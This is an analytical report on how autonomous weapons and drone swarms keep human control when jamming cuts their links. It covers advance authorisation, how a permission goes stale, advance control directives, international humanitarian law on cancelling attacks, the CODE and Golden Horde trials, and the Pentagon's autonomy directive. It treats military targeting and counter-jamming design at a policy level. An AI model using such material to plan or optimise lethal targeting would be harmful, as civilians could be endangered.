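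Positive control allows a drone to finish its final dive after losing contact. Once a bomber crew had a confirmed order to attack, it didn't have to turn back whenever the radio went quiet, although commanders could still recall it. For a drone, the operator's marking of a specific target can serve as that order. The drone doesn't attack if the link fails before the target is marked. If the link fails just afterwards, the drone carries out a decision that a person has already made.

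The comparison is weaker on enforcement. Burr cites a former Air Force pilot who wrote that the B-52 had no electronic lock to keep its crew from arming and dropping the bombs, so the rule depended on the crew's integrity. A drone can't disobey in that way. But a bomber crew would have noticed if it was flying the wrong way, and the Fire Scout over Maryland had nobody on board to notice.

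## Can a person authorise an attack in advance and still control it?

A bomber crew with a confirmed order could still notice that something was wrong, but a drone that has lost its link can only follow decisions that people made beforehand. These may include advance authorisation, which is permission to attack within stated limits of target, place and time. A person who gives this permission keeps real control if they can tell what the weapon will attack and why the attack will still be justified when it happens. That becomes harder as the permission gets broader and older.

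### What can a person approve?

There are at least five ways to give permission over a link that is weak, intermittent or likely to fail.

| What the person gives | What the weapon may then do | What could make the attack wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of one designated target | Attack that object and no other | People have come close to it, or it is no longer a lawful target |
| Approval of a target category within an area and a time limit | Attack any object there that matches | A harmless object matches, or a navigation error shifts the area |
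| Permission that expires unless renewed | Attack until the timer runs out | Something has changed since the last renewal |
| A yes-or-no answer to a still image | Attack the object in the picture after a "yes" | Something has changed since the picture, or was outside the frame |
| Written instructions for foreseeable contingencies | Follow the instruction that fits what its sensors detect | Nobody foresaw the situation, or the sensors are wrong |

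The narrowest form of advance approval covers one designated target, but somebody still has to decide what happens if the weapon can't find it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets. A pilot normally chooses a type of target and assigns a particular one to each bomb. The manufacturer lets customers set their own rules on whether a bomb may attack something else if it can't find its assigned target, and has said that an upgrade might let the bomb select a second target automatically. A change in settings could then extend approval from one object to a category of objects.

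People already authorise attacks by category with the radar-hunting Harpy. Before launch, they choose which radar signals it may attack and how closely a signal must match. According to the manufacturer, it breaks off automatically if the radar stops transmitting before impact. This cancels the attack without a communications link, but only the radar's silence triggers it.

The limits on a permission are only as reliable as the equipment that enforces them. If a drone miscalculates its position, the area it treats as approved shifts by the same distance. A time limit is harder to disrupt, because an onboard clock that counts from launch needs no outside signal. Setting that clock by satellite navigation during the flight would be a mistake, because a spoofer could then change the time.

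### How permission goes stale

Any permission depends on facts that may change after a person gives it. Suppose an area is empty of civilian vehicles when the permission begins. Vehicles that the software would wrongly accept as targets then enter at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that at least one enters within t hours is:

1 − e^(−λt)

If λ is 0.2, an illustrative value meaning one such vehicle every five hours on average, the chance is about 5 percent in 15 minutes and 33 percent in two hours. The formula assumes that vehicles arrive independently and at a constant average rate. It gives only the chance that a wrong target enters the area, and the weapon may never detect that vehicle or may find the real target first.

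If four civilian trucks passed each hour and the software mistook 5 percent of them for military ones, it would make an average of 0.2 such mistakes an hour. If people started to flee a nearby village and traffic rose to 40 civilian trucks an hour, the average would rise to 2.

| Length of permission | 4 civilian trucks an hour | 40 civilian trucks an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.7% | 6% |
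| 15 minutes | 5% | 39% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 98% |

A planner who allowed 15 minutes because the road was quiet would have accepted a 5 percent risk, but the actual risk would be 39 percent. Traffic may well increase just as the weapon begins its search, because fighting makes people flee.

The planner can also turn the formula around to find the longest permission that keeps the risk below a chosen level p:

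t = −ln(1 − p)/λ

For a risk of 1 percent, this gives three minutes on the quiet road and only 18 seconds during the evacuation.

Permission can also become outdated even if the software makes no mistake. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian vehicle that can be a lawful target only while an army is borrowing it to carry soldiers to the front. An hour later, the vehicle may look the same but be back with its owner. Sari cites a similar example from the British military manual, in which a headquarters stops being a military target once the unit has moved elsewhere. The attacker's own troops might also reach the area, or a ceasefire might begin.

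The rates of independent causes add up. If three independent changes could each make the attack wrong, and each happens at an average rate of 0.2 an hour, the chance of at least one in two hours is 70 percent. Approving a single designated target removes the risk that the weapon will search for and choose the wrong vehicle, but the right vehicle's status or surroundings may still change after approval.

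### Renewing the permission

One remedy is to give each permission a short time limit and let the operator renew it. If no renewal arrives in time, the weapon may no longer attack. A renewal needs very little data, so it can work over a link that cannot carry video.

Suppose the operator tries to renew a weapon's permission to attack once a minute, and jamming blocks 80 percent of the attempts. If the losses are independent, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5 percent, over a 15-minute permission and 33 percent over a five-minute one. A shorter permission is therefore more likely to lapse while the operator still wants the attack to go ahead, though it is less likely to be out of date. Real jamming often blocks many messages in a row, which makes lapses more common.

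Renewing permission restores control only if somebody has checked that the attack is still justified. If the operator's equipment renews permission automatically, the message shows only that the equipment and the link are working. The operator may not need a picture from the attacking drone to make this check, because a reconnaissance drone with a better link may be able to show that the area is still clear.

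American policy has included a related idea since 2012. As Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) describe it in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operator intended should end the attack or seek further human input before continuing. If jamming prevents the weapon from reaching anyone, it must end the attack. Jamming therefore becomes an effective defence again, which is an unavoidable drawback of permission that really expires.

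### A picture and ninety seconds

A person can keep a permission current by renewing it, but may never have seen the target. The drone could send them a still image over a link that carries 10 kilobits a second and wait for their approval before attacking.

The person's decision takes time too. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an AI system, and a legal officer who has 30 seconds to give advice. The commander is at a headquarters and the article is not about weak links, but a person looking at an image from a drone also needs time to think. If the image takes 40 seconds to arrive, the decision 90 and the reply 2, the image is 132 seconds old when the drone receives the reply. In that time, a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would have moved 1.8 kilometres.

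If the drone has followed the truck during the wait, the operator's approval still applies to the right vehicle. But the operator approved the attack when the truck was on an empty road, and it may now be outside a clinic. With a moving target, the operator would need to see a second picture shortly before the attack, or at least be able to send a late cancellation.

If the link can't carry even a picture, the drone could send a label with a confidence score, which is 0.94 in The Cove's example. Devitt (2023) explains in *Meaningful Human Command* why such a score can mislead. A sensor may report 95 percent confidence that it has found an enemy truck when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs of wheels, or when fog is making it classify every vehicle as a truck. The score measures how well the image fits what the software has learned, not the chance that the truck is real.

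The Cove article proposes that the legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". This is hard to establish over a low-bandwidth link, because the picture and the label both come from the same drone. An earlier sighting by a reconnaissance crew would help. Without one, the operator may have little reason to refuse, and the approval becomes a formality. The article recounts reports that Israeli personnel took about 20 seconds to approve targets suggested by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military rejects the figures in the original reporting and says the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

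### Advance control directives

Written instructions are the most ambitious of the five schemes because they must cover events that have not happened yet. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a formal document called an advance control directive, which would govern an autonomous system for a set period during which people can't communicate with it. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out the treatment they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

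Devitt offers a method for writing these documents. If a military believes that using an autonomous weapon is justified in a given case, Devitt argues, it should set out the justification in a directive that others can examine. Devitt does not propose a legal standard for what the documents should permit or argue that any particular weapon is justified. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship.

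The team preparing the directive would include the commander, legal advisers, decision scientists, and experts in simulation, technology and operations. They would rehearse possible events in simulation, slowing down very fast actions and speeding up slow ones, such as a long undersea patrol, so that people could consider each decision at a human pace. From these rehearsals they would work out which conditions should trigger which actions. The commander who signs the directive would need to know the system intimately. More senior commanders would need to understand its main decision points and would generally accept ultimate responsibility for its use.

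Devitt lists nine kinds of content and leaves the details to each country:

- a description of the system, including its sensors, communications and weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions in which people can rely on it
- the types of mission that the directive authorises, and their parameters
- the legal obligations and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
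- who is responsible for which functions, including the manufacturer and any subordinates
- safety procedures
- arrangements for recovering or dealing with a damaged machine
- records of what the system did and what was happening around it

Once out of contact, the system would compare its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the instructions for the closest match. It would send its records when communication returned. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested some of the engineering for such missions in its CODE trials.

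Australia already has some of the material that a directive would need. Devitt cites a 2019 government paper that describes controls at each stage of an autonomous weapon's life, from design and testing to the government's decision to deploy it and the targeting permissions for its use. The paper also requires an auditable record of decisions. Devitt wants commanders to be involved from the design stage, when they can still influence a weapon's limits and safeguards. The Australian controls show that a directive would fit existing procedures, but they are not evidence that it would work in combat.

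Devitt acknowledges that the medical evidence is discouraging. Care directives have helped some patients, such as those with dementia, but a large body of research has found little connection between them and the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and patients can't discuss every combination of prognosis and treatment beforehand. Planners in a war also face an opponent who is trying to make their plans fail.

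The number of possible situations also grows very quickly. Ten yes-or-no questions about a scene, such as whether the launcher has moved or whether anyone is standing next to it, have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and thirty have more than a billion. The team will have to write rules for broad groups of situations and a default for everything else. The safest default is not to attack. Devitt's list has no separate entry for the default or for an expiry time. Both could come under the mission's parameters, but they are important enough to list separately.

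When something unexpected happens, doctors and relatives can also interpret a care directive by asking what the patient would have wanted. A weapon without a communications link has no such interpreter, and Devitt accepts that it could neither change its decision nor depart from its authorised actions. That makes the weapon easier to limit but also commits the commander to the plan. Devitt mentions the Battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

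The analogy is weakest on consent. A patient accepts risks to their own body, whereas a commander mostly accepts risks to other people. Devitt replies that commanders also face risks, because they may bear legal responsibility and suffer moral injury if the weapon causes unintended harm. Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but the people in the target area still have not consented to the risks they face.

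Devitt makes better use of the analogy when discussing information. A patient's consent may be invalid if doctors misled them, and likewise a commander who sees only selected facts can't take full moral responsibility for signing a directive. On that view, a manufacturer's untested accuracy figure isn't a sufficient basis for signing.

### Does the law require someone to be able to cancel?

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It is unclear how this requirement applies to a weapon that nobody can contact.

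The duty could be read as applying only while someone can intervene. The ICRC's summary of the rule calls on attackers to do everything feasible to cancel, where "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If jamming has cut the link, the operator can't cancel. The phrase "becomes apparent" also supports this reading, because nothing new can become apparent to an operator who receives no information. The text also doesn't specify who must cancel. Sari cites the lawyer William Boothby, who thinks the wording of Article 57(2) leaves open whether a machine may take precautions. If it may, a weapon that breaks off its attack when its target no longer matches might satisfy part of the duty.

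The opposing view is that planners may not choose to make cancellation impossible, because they could then escape the duty to cancel an attack by buying weapons without receivers. In *Targeting people*, a policy note for the British campaign group Article 36, Brehm (2019) argues that an attacker must be able to assess the expected harm and to suspend or cancel the attack. The ICRC says that instructions given in advance "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions", because the duty to cancel continues. The law may require a commander to use a weapon that allows a person to intervene if this is feasible and would reduce civilian harm.

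Even the ICRC doesn't conclude that every weapon without a communications link is unlawful. It says that if users can't monitor and deactivate an autonomous weapon, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself, and must have a backup that deactivates it when it no longer serves the military purpose it was launched for. In practice, that would require some form of expiry.

The two readings conflict less if one applies to operators and the other to planners. An operator whose link fails unexpectedly can't be at fault for not doing what the failure made impossible. But planners in Ukraine know that jamming is likely, so they have to consider before launch whether a connected weapon could carry out the attack. If a fibre-optic drone is available and can reach the target, sending a weapon that searches for targets on its own would be hard to justify. If no connected weapon can reach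 the target, planners may still be able to attack lawfully, but only if they can judge the attack acceptable without relying on anyone to stop it later.

Approving a category of targets creates a further difficulty, because attackers must also do everything feasible to verify what they are attacking. Sari, a professor of international law, divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such a target, and confirming that this particular object is the target. A person who approves rocket launchers as a category before launch can decide that they are lawful targets, but can't confirm that the object the weapon later finds is a launcher and not a lorry.

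The ICRC says users must consider every strike that could happen throughout the area and period, including foreseeable changes. Sari replies that this still leaves the actual object unverified. He argues that anyone who insists that only people may make legal assessments must conclude that all weapons that select their own targets are unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe. The alternative is to accept that machines may do part of the verification. Most states seem to accept some role for machines. SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, found apparent agreement that people may use autonomous functions to help make these judgements, and that the law limits how far they can rely on those functions.

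Sari is right that nobody can verify an object before it is found. But if software does the final check, the ICRC's test matters more, because the limits on category, area and time are then the main things a person still controls.

Those limits also have to ensure that the attack complies with the proportionality rule, which prohibits attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Sari sees three ways to apply that rule after launch. People can make the judgement with information from the weapon's sensors, software can make it, or the weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Jamming rules out human judgement, and Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI is not sophisticated enough to apply it. That leaves breaking off, which would make the weapon much less useful where civilians are present. It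 would also protect people better than property, because almost any attack in a town puts some civilian building at risk.

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on how out of date a permission may be. The ICRC says that sending an autonomous weapon after a type of military vehicle would be indiscriminate if one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. A 33 percent chance that a vehicle the weapon would mistake for its target will arrive would surely meet that description, but 5 percent is harder to judge. Sari notes that earlier SIPRI research treated how long an assessment remains valid after launch as an open question.

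### Is it any different from firing a shell?

Nobody could recall an artillery shell or an older cruise missile after launch. Armies use such weapons lawfully, so the duty to cancel an attack can't require every weapon to have a working link, and the lack of one isn't enough to make a weapon illegal. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) makes the related complaint that critics misunderstand the rule on distinguishing military from civilian targets and define autonomous weapons too broadly.

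The comparison works less well over longer periods. If a reason to cancel an attack arises once every five hours on average, the chance of one arising is about 0.3 percent during a shell's one-minute flight, 10 percent during a cruise missile's half-hour flight of 450 kilometres, and 33 percent during a drone's two-hour search. A drone's final dive therefore resembles a shell's flight, but a long search is more like a cruise missile's. Artillery crews can also stop after the first few shells if an observer reports a mistake.

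A person who fires a shell chooses where it should land. If its blast is dangerous within 50 metres, an accurate shell threatens an area of about 0.008 square kilometres. A weapon that searches a square 2 kilometres on each side covers 4 square kilometres, about 500 times as much. The weapon won't damage all of that area, but it could target a family driving through the far corner, whom the shell would not affect. Sari cites a similar contrast between the HARM missile, which has only a short time to find its target radar, and the Harpy, which can search for two and a half hours.

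A weapon with recognition software can be safer than a shell in one respect. If a launcher drives away and a civilian car parks in its place, the shell will still hit that spot, whereas a drone could detect that the object no longer matches and break off. A person could approve an attack on one launcher at one location for a few minutes. The software could check before impact that the launcher was still there and cancel the attack if it was not, but it could not choose another target.

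## How are drone swarms and uncrewed wingmen designed to work without communications?

A lone drone that can't find its one approved target has to break off, but in a group, another drone may have seen the target move and can pass on its new position. Militaries also want groups because one person could then direct many aircraft. But a group depends on two kinds of link, one between the operator and the group and one between the drones themselves. Jamming can cut either kind while the other still works.

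### Long links and short ones

Suppose six drones fly 500 metres apart, with their operator 50 kilometres behind them and a jammer 5 kilometres ahead. If all the transmitters have equal power in open space, the jamming that reaches a drone is 100 times stronger than the operator's signal but 100 times weaker than the signal from the next drone. The drones can therefore still share what they see while the jamming blocks the operator's commands, including any order to stop.

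Drones may also be able to communicate with an operator but not with one another. This can happen with fibre-optic drones, which may each be connected only to a pilot. It can also happen when a jammer close to the target drowns out the signals between drones while a satellite link to the operator still works. The operator then has to divide up the targets and steer each drone separately, which cancels much of the saving in people from using a swarm.

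A group of drones can also act as a mesh network and relay commands to members that have lost contact. If each of six drones independently had a 20 percent chance of keeping contact, at least one would keep it 74 percent of the time. The benefit in practice is probably smaller, because a jammer that blocks one drone usually blocks its neighbours too.

### Who attacks what?

The simplest way to divide targets is to let one drone lead, but the group then fails if an opponent shoots the leader down. Alternatively, every drone can run the same software on the same data, so that each works out the same division of targets. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Collaborative Weapons Work Together to Respond to Changing Conditions* (2021) describes such a system as "completely decentralized".

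This fails when members have different information. Suppose drone A is flying towards a launcher and drone B towards a radar when A sees a second launcher, closer to B. A's software leaves the new target to B. If B never receives A's report of the sighting, it continues towards the radar and neither drone attacks the second launcher. If both drones see the second launcher but neither knows that the other has, both may turn towards it and abandon their original targets.

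One remedy is to assign targets through a kind of auction. Each drone sends the others an estimate of how quickly it could reach a target, and the drone with the lowest estimate is assigned to it. The messages are short, and each carries a timestamp so that newer information replaces older. But if jamming splits the group in two, each half may assign its own drone to the same target.

If six drones choose at random among six equally good targets, without communicating, the average number of targets they attack is:

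6 × (1 − (5/6)⁶) ≈ 4

Drones that can't communicate may choose the same target and let others escape. Planners can prevent this by assigning each drone its own target before launch, but the plan then can't adapt if a target moves. A sensible design uses the plan as a default and changes it only when messages get through. Drones can also plan routes that keep them within radio range or bring them back to it. The U.S. Army's *Collaborative Autonomy* reports that robots mapping a building worked much more efficiently when they planned around radio connectivity.

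Letting a group of drones divide an approved list of targets delegates fairly little, because a person has chosen every object on the list. If the group adds an object that nobody has approved, it is selecting a target.

### DARPA's CODE trials

DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) aimed to reduce the number of people each drone needed. Most military drones at the time needed a pilot and a sensor operator to control them continuously, with analysts in support. According to DARPA's *CODE*, new software on existing aircraft would let one supervisor direct a whole group, approving or rejecting the actions the aircraft recommended. The aircraft would attack "under established rules of engagement", a military's orders on when and how its units may use force.

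After early flights in California with small RQ-23 Tigershark drones, DARPA ran three weeks of tests in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones. A human commander supervised them at first. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports that the aircraft then lost communications and GPS for long periods but continued the mission "without live human direction". Facing simulated air defences, they searched for and engaged planned targets and "pop-up" targets that appeared during the mission.

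The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six Tigersharks and up to 14 simulated aircraft against virtual targets. DARPA (2019) explained that an aircraft that lost contact would previously revert to its last programmed mission, whereas a CODE group could share information and respond to new threats. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. The testers scaled the simulated threats to match, but radio messages and software don't slow down in proportion, so faster aircraft would have less time to coordinate.

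DARPA describes a mission team tracking the aircraft from an operations centre, so the demonstration doesn't establish that one operator is enough for 20 aircraft. That ratio would have been a large improvement on the existing minimum of one operator per drone.

The trials also give less assurance of human approval than the programme's description does. A supervisor can reject a recommended attack only while the link works. Once the link failed in the trials, nobody could approve an attack on a particular pop-up target, so any permission had to come from objectives and rules that people had set earlier. With real weapons, the aircraft would be selecting the target unless a person had already chosen the specific group that the target belonged to.

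DARPA arranged to hand CODE to the US Navy's aviation command in 2019, as a software library that other services could use. This made it available for future weapons but did not put it into service.

### Golden Horde's cooperating bombs

The US Air Force tried similar ideas with real bombs. In the Golden Horde programme, its research laboratory, AFRL, fitted radios and new processors to Small Diameter Bombs, which glide to their targets. These bombs normally have one preprogrammed target each. The modified bombs could change their assignments in flight, for example if air defences shot one of them down, according to Aviation Week's *Small Bombs, Jet-Powered Decoys To Demo Semi-Autonomy*.

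According to AFRL's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum*, the weapons could attack only targets or specific target groups that a human operator had selected during mission planning. Planners also loaded rules of engagement and a "playbook" of permitted group behaviours, and the bombs could not invent new behaviours. The rules specified what a bomb should do if it found no acceptable option.

On December 15, 2020, an F-16 dropped two of the bombs. They made contact with each other and detected a GPS jammer, but their rules ranked other targets higher, so they selected the two with the highest priority. They missed both because, as AFRL (2021) acknowledged, an improper software load kept the new guidance commands from reaching their navigation systems. The failsafe worked, and the bombs hit a location that people had chosen in advance. But in combat, a commander without a link might not find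 out until after impact that the bombs had missed the targets they selected.

AFRL fixed the fault, and in February 2021 four bombs identified a pop-up target, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. In the last test, in May, two F-16s released six bombs, and a ground station sent them a new high-priority target. Their software chose which bomb should attack it, and had to check which had enough range left because glide bombs have no engine.

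The new target in May came from outside the group, so the bombs only had to divide the work. The February case is harder to reconcile with the rule that a human selects every target. Norma Taylor, who managed the programme, explained in Defense News' *US Air Force gears up for first flight test of Golden Horde* that planners define a zone, list the known targets in it and give the weapons priorities in case there are others. A bomb that finds a higher-priority target in the zone is allowed to switch to it.

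AFRL called the bombs semi-autonomous because they followed their rules and used only approved plays. The Pentagon's definition, however, depends on whether an operator selected the target or specific group of targets. A bomb would meet that definition if planners knew that a particular air-defence battery was in the zone and the bomb found one of its launchers that they had not located. If planners had only ranked launchers above radars, the bomb would be carrying out a bounded search and would not meet the definition, however strictly it followed its rules. One advantage of Golden Horde is that a glide bomb is in the air only for minutes, so its permission to attack has little time to become outdated.

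The bombs could communicate with each other in all three tests. The results are therefore good evidence that a small group can cooperate without an operator's help, but weak evidence about what happens if jamming cuts the links between its members. In a later phase, AFRL aimed to produce results "even with severely degraded connectivity". The laboratory had no plan to field the technology on this bomb. It cancelled flights that would have added networked decoys and moved most of the work into simulation.

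### Replicator and its successors

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, an initiative to quickly start mass-producing new weapons, especially cheap uncrewed ones. Its software contracts dealt with the two link problems separately. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024) reports awards to seven companies under two projects. ORIENT was for more resilient command-and-control networks, and ACT was for software that lets groups of drones work as a team.

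Anduril received one ACT contract. The company's announcement, in ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024), says its software will coordinate thousands of uncrewed vehicles where communications and satellite navigation are denied. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command similarly describes software capable of coordinating "hundreds or thousands of unmanned assets" and helping them withstand jamming. These statements describe intended capabilities, not test results. The software presumably relies on some links surviving even where communications are "denied", because drones can't share new information if every link between them has failed.

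Hicks and Sherman (2026) write in *Move Fast and Scale* that Replicator's main aims and funding have outlasted the administration that created it. Hicks announced the initiative as deputy defence secretary, so this is an insider's view, but the budget supports it. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, started in late 2025 with $225 million. CSIS reports that the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much.

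On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of such systems across the armed forces. The command will probably not exist for about a year, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Until then, an office for unmanned systems, which already oversees Replicator's successor, will prepare for it. The plans described in Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) mostly concern buying, testing and careers. They include testing autonomous systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat, which could lead to group software being used against real opponents sooner.

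### Wingmen and one-operator strikes

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The US Air Force wants 500 combat-ready, "semi-autonomous" aircraft by 2032 and eventually 1,000, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. Anduril and General Atomics won production contracts in June 2026.

In early October an F-22 pilot directed one of these jets in flight for the first time. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the pilot gave general tactical orders to a single YFQ-44A, and its software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. The concept leaves higher-level tactical decisions with the crewed aircraft, according to Singsit (2026) in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. The US Navy had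 tested a similar arrangement the previous December, when two target drones directed by a simulated F/A-18 defended patrol areas against simulated enemy aircraft (Southern Maryland News Net, *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft*).

A nearby pilot has a much stronger link to an uncrewed wingman than a distant ground station does, but may have to stop transmitting to avoid detection, or may be shot down. The wingman's last order then determines what it can properly do next. "Attack that aircraft" identifies a target, much as an operator does by marking a truck. If the order was "Defend this area", the wingman has to decide which aircraft to attack, and calling it "semi-autonomous" doesn't make clear whether it may do so after losing contact with the pilot.

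Boeing's MQ-28 in Australia follows the same general idea, and China has shown uncrewed wingmen at a military parade. European programmes are also fitting autonomy software to prototypes, according to Shephard's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts*. Parades and prototype flights reveal little about what an aircraft would do after losing contact.

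The most explicit account of who approves an attack comes from a company, Auterion. Defense and Munitions reports that one operator used Auterion's software to send three drones with live warheads against three targets at a military range in Florida. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation and the final approach. As with target lock on a single drone, the drones need a link only until the operator gives permission.

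### What is in use in Ukraine?

A typical drone strike in Ukraine takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander, according to CSIS. Ukraine's Delta software shows such teams where drones are, keeps the drones out of each other's way and carries live video. Delta is widely used, but people still divide up the work, and they need a connection to redirect a drone in flight.

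Ukrainian companies such as Swarmer are developing software that lets several drones share a task. Auterion says it has shipped more than 30,000 guidance kits to Ukraine, but crews with these kits may not be using such software. CSIS writes that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can handle a whole mission alone, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. In the same analysis, CSIS writes that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", so its assessment of the V2U isn't entirely consistent.

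The visual markings on V2Us suggest a way for drones to coordinate without radio. Jamming can't stop a drone from following a marked neighbour by sight, but the two have to stay within sight of each other, and they can't use a painted mark to communicate that a target has moved. The Molniyas that attacked the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia also flew together without radio signals. Drones can do this if each carries its own copy of the plan, but if one detects a reason to break off, it can't warn the others by radio.

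## What do national policies require when communications are lost?

A drone that has lost communications follows the rules its designers built in. In the United States, those designers have to comply with Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version of the directive dropped the 2012 version's explicit rule on lost communications, although other provisions have most of the same effect. President Trump ordered another revision in June 2026.

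### The rule of 2012

The Department of Defense's 2012 rule covered semi-autonomous weapons carried by or built into uncrewed platforms. If communications failed or degraded, such a weapon could not attack any target or specific group of targets unless it had been "previously selected by an authorized human operator".

The rule allowed a drone with target lock to finish its attack after losing the link, because its operator had already chosen the target. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 loitering munition, for example, could pursue a selected target after losing their data connection, though operators otherwise steered them until the final dive. The rule also allowed a drone to re-acquire a marked truck, provided it was the same truck, and to attack any tank in a formation that the operator had selected as a group.

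The rule seems to have let a weapon re-acquire a target but not search for any tank of a certain model, even within a small area that someone had approved before launch. The word "degraded" also meant that a weapon could not start choosing targets just because its video had become too poor for the operator to choose them.

The rule kept a weapon that the Pentagon had approved as semi-autonomous from becoming autonomous when an opponent jammed its communications, but it did not ban autonomous weapons. A weapon that broke the rule could still enter service if three senior officials approved it before development and again before fielding.

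### What changed in 2023

The sentence on lost communications does not appear in the 2023 directive's policy section, its rules on testing and review, or its glossary. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a repost of a Pentagon news article, describes the core of the directive as unchanged. There seems to be no official explanation for the omission.

The rules on approval preserve much of its effect. Under the 2023 text, the Department of Defense exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone designed to search for trucks after losing its link has such a mode, so senior officials must approve it. Commanders also need approval to modify a weapon to work this way, so a unit whose drones were jammed more often could not turn on a search function without it.

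The department seems to have replaced a specific design rule with a general rule about who must approve a weapon. The new rule is weaker in one respect, because it depends on what the designers intended. Suppose a drone loses its link, then loses sight of a marked truck and attacks a similar one. Under the 2012 rule, the obvious question would have been whether an operator had selected the truck it attacked. Under the 2023 text, the designers could say that they had intended the drone only to re-acquire its target, so it had no autonomous mode and needed no senior review.

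| Question | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| May a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform choose a new target after losing its link? | Not without senior approval | Not without senior approval of an autonomous mode |
| What limits must an attack stay within? | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| What must the weapon do if it can't? | End the attack or "seek" operator input | End the attack or "obtain" operator input |
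| Does jamming count as a cause of failure? | Yes | Yes |
| Which supervised defensive weapons need no senior review? | Those defending crewed sites, or on board the crewed platforms they defend | Also some networked defences and those protecting uncrewed vehicles |

The 2023 version of the directive also explains what it means to minimise failures, which can result from jamming, spoofing or decoys. Designers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. Designers don't have to make the risk as low as possible. For example, a drone that always went home when jammed would avoid wrong attacks after losing contact, but the directive doesn't require this.

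### When must the weapon stop?

The 2023 wording, like the 2012 wording, requires a weapon that can't complete an attack as intended to end it or get further instructions. It changes "seek" to "obtain", a small but useful change for jammed weapons. Someone could have argued that the 2012 wording let a drone continue once it had sent a request over a dead link, because it had sought input. Under the 2023 wording, the drone has to receive an answer before it continues.

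Losing the link does not by itself trigger this duty. If an operator has told a drone to attack a particular launcher within ten minutes and inside a certain area, the drone may continue without contact as long as it can stay within those limits. It has to break off the attack when the time runs out or it leaves the area. The directive does not specify what the drone should do next, so designers have to choose whether it flies home, lands or destroys itself.

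The drone can measure time with its own clock, but jamming often makes its position uncertain too. Suppose that the permitted area is a square 2 kilometres on each side, and that the drone's estimate of its position could be wrong by e kilometres in any direction. To be sure of staying inside, it must keep that far from every edge, which leaves an area of:

A = (2 − 2e)²

With an error of 200 metres, the drone can use 2.56 square kilometres, or 64 percent of the square. At 500 metres it can use only a quarter, and at 1 kilometre none. If the error grew by 20 metres a minute, a cautious design would have to end the search after 50 minutes even without a time limit. This works only if the software can estimate how large its error might be, which spoofing can prevent.

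The duty is also only as strict as the commander's intentions. The directive sets no maximum area or time, so if a commander approves a two-hour search of a whole district, the duty places few limits on the weapon.

### Weapons that find the target after launch

Homing missiles that lock on after launch usually have no operator link to lose. The Department of Defense classifies them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics and training to "maximize the probability" that only targets an operator selected will be in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area in which it can detect something when it turns on.

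This requires best effort but sets no minimum probability. A crew firing at a ship 450 kilometres away in busy waters might do everything possible and still have a poor chance of finding only the right ship. It would be hard to call that selection by an operator, but the definition doesn't clearly exclude it.

The same difficulty can affect a drone swarm that loses contact on the way to its target. In a hypothetical scenario published by Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The operator selected the tanks as a group, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

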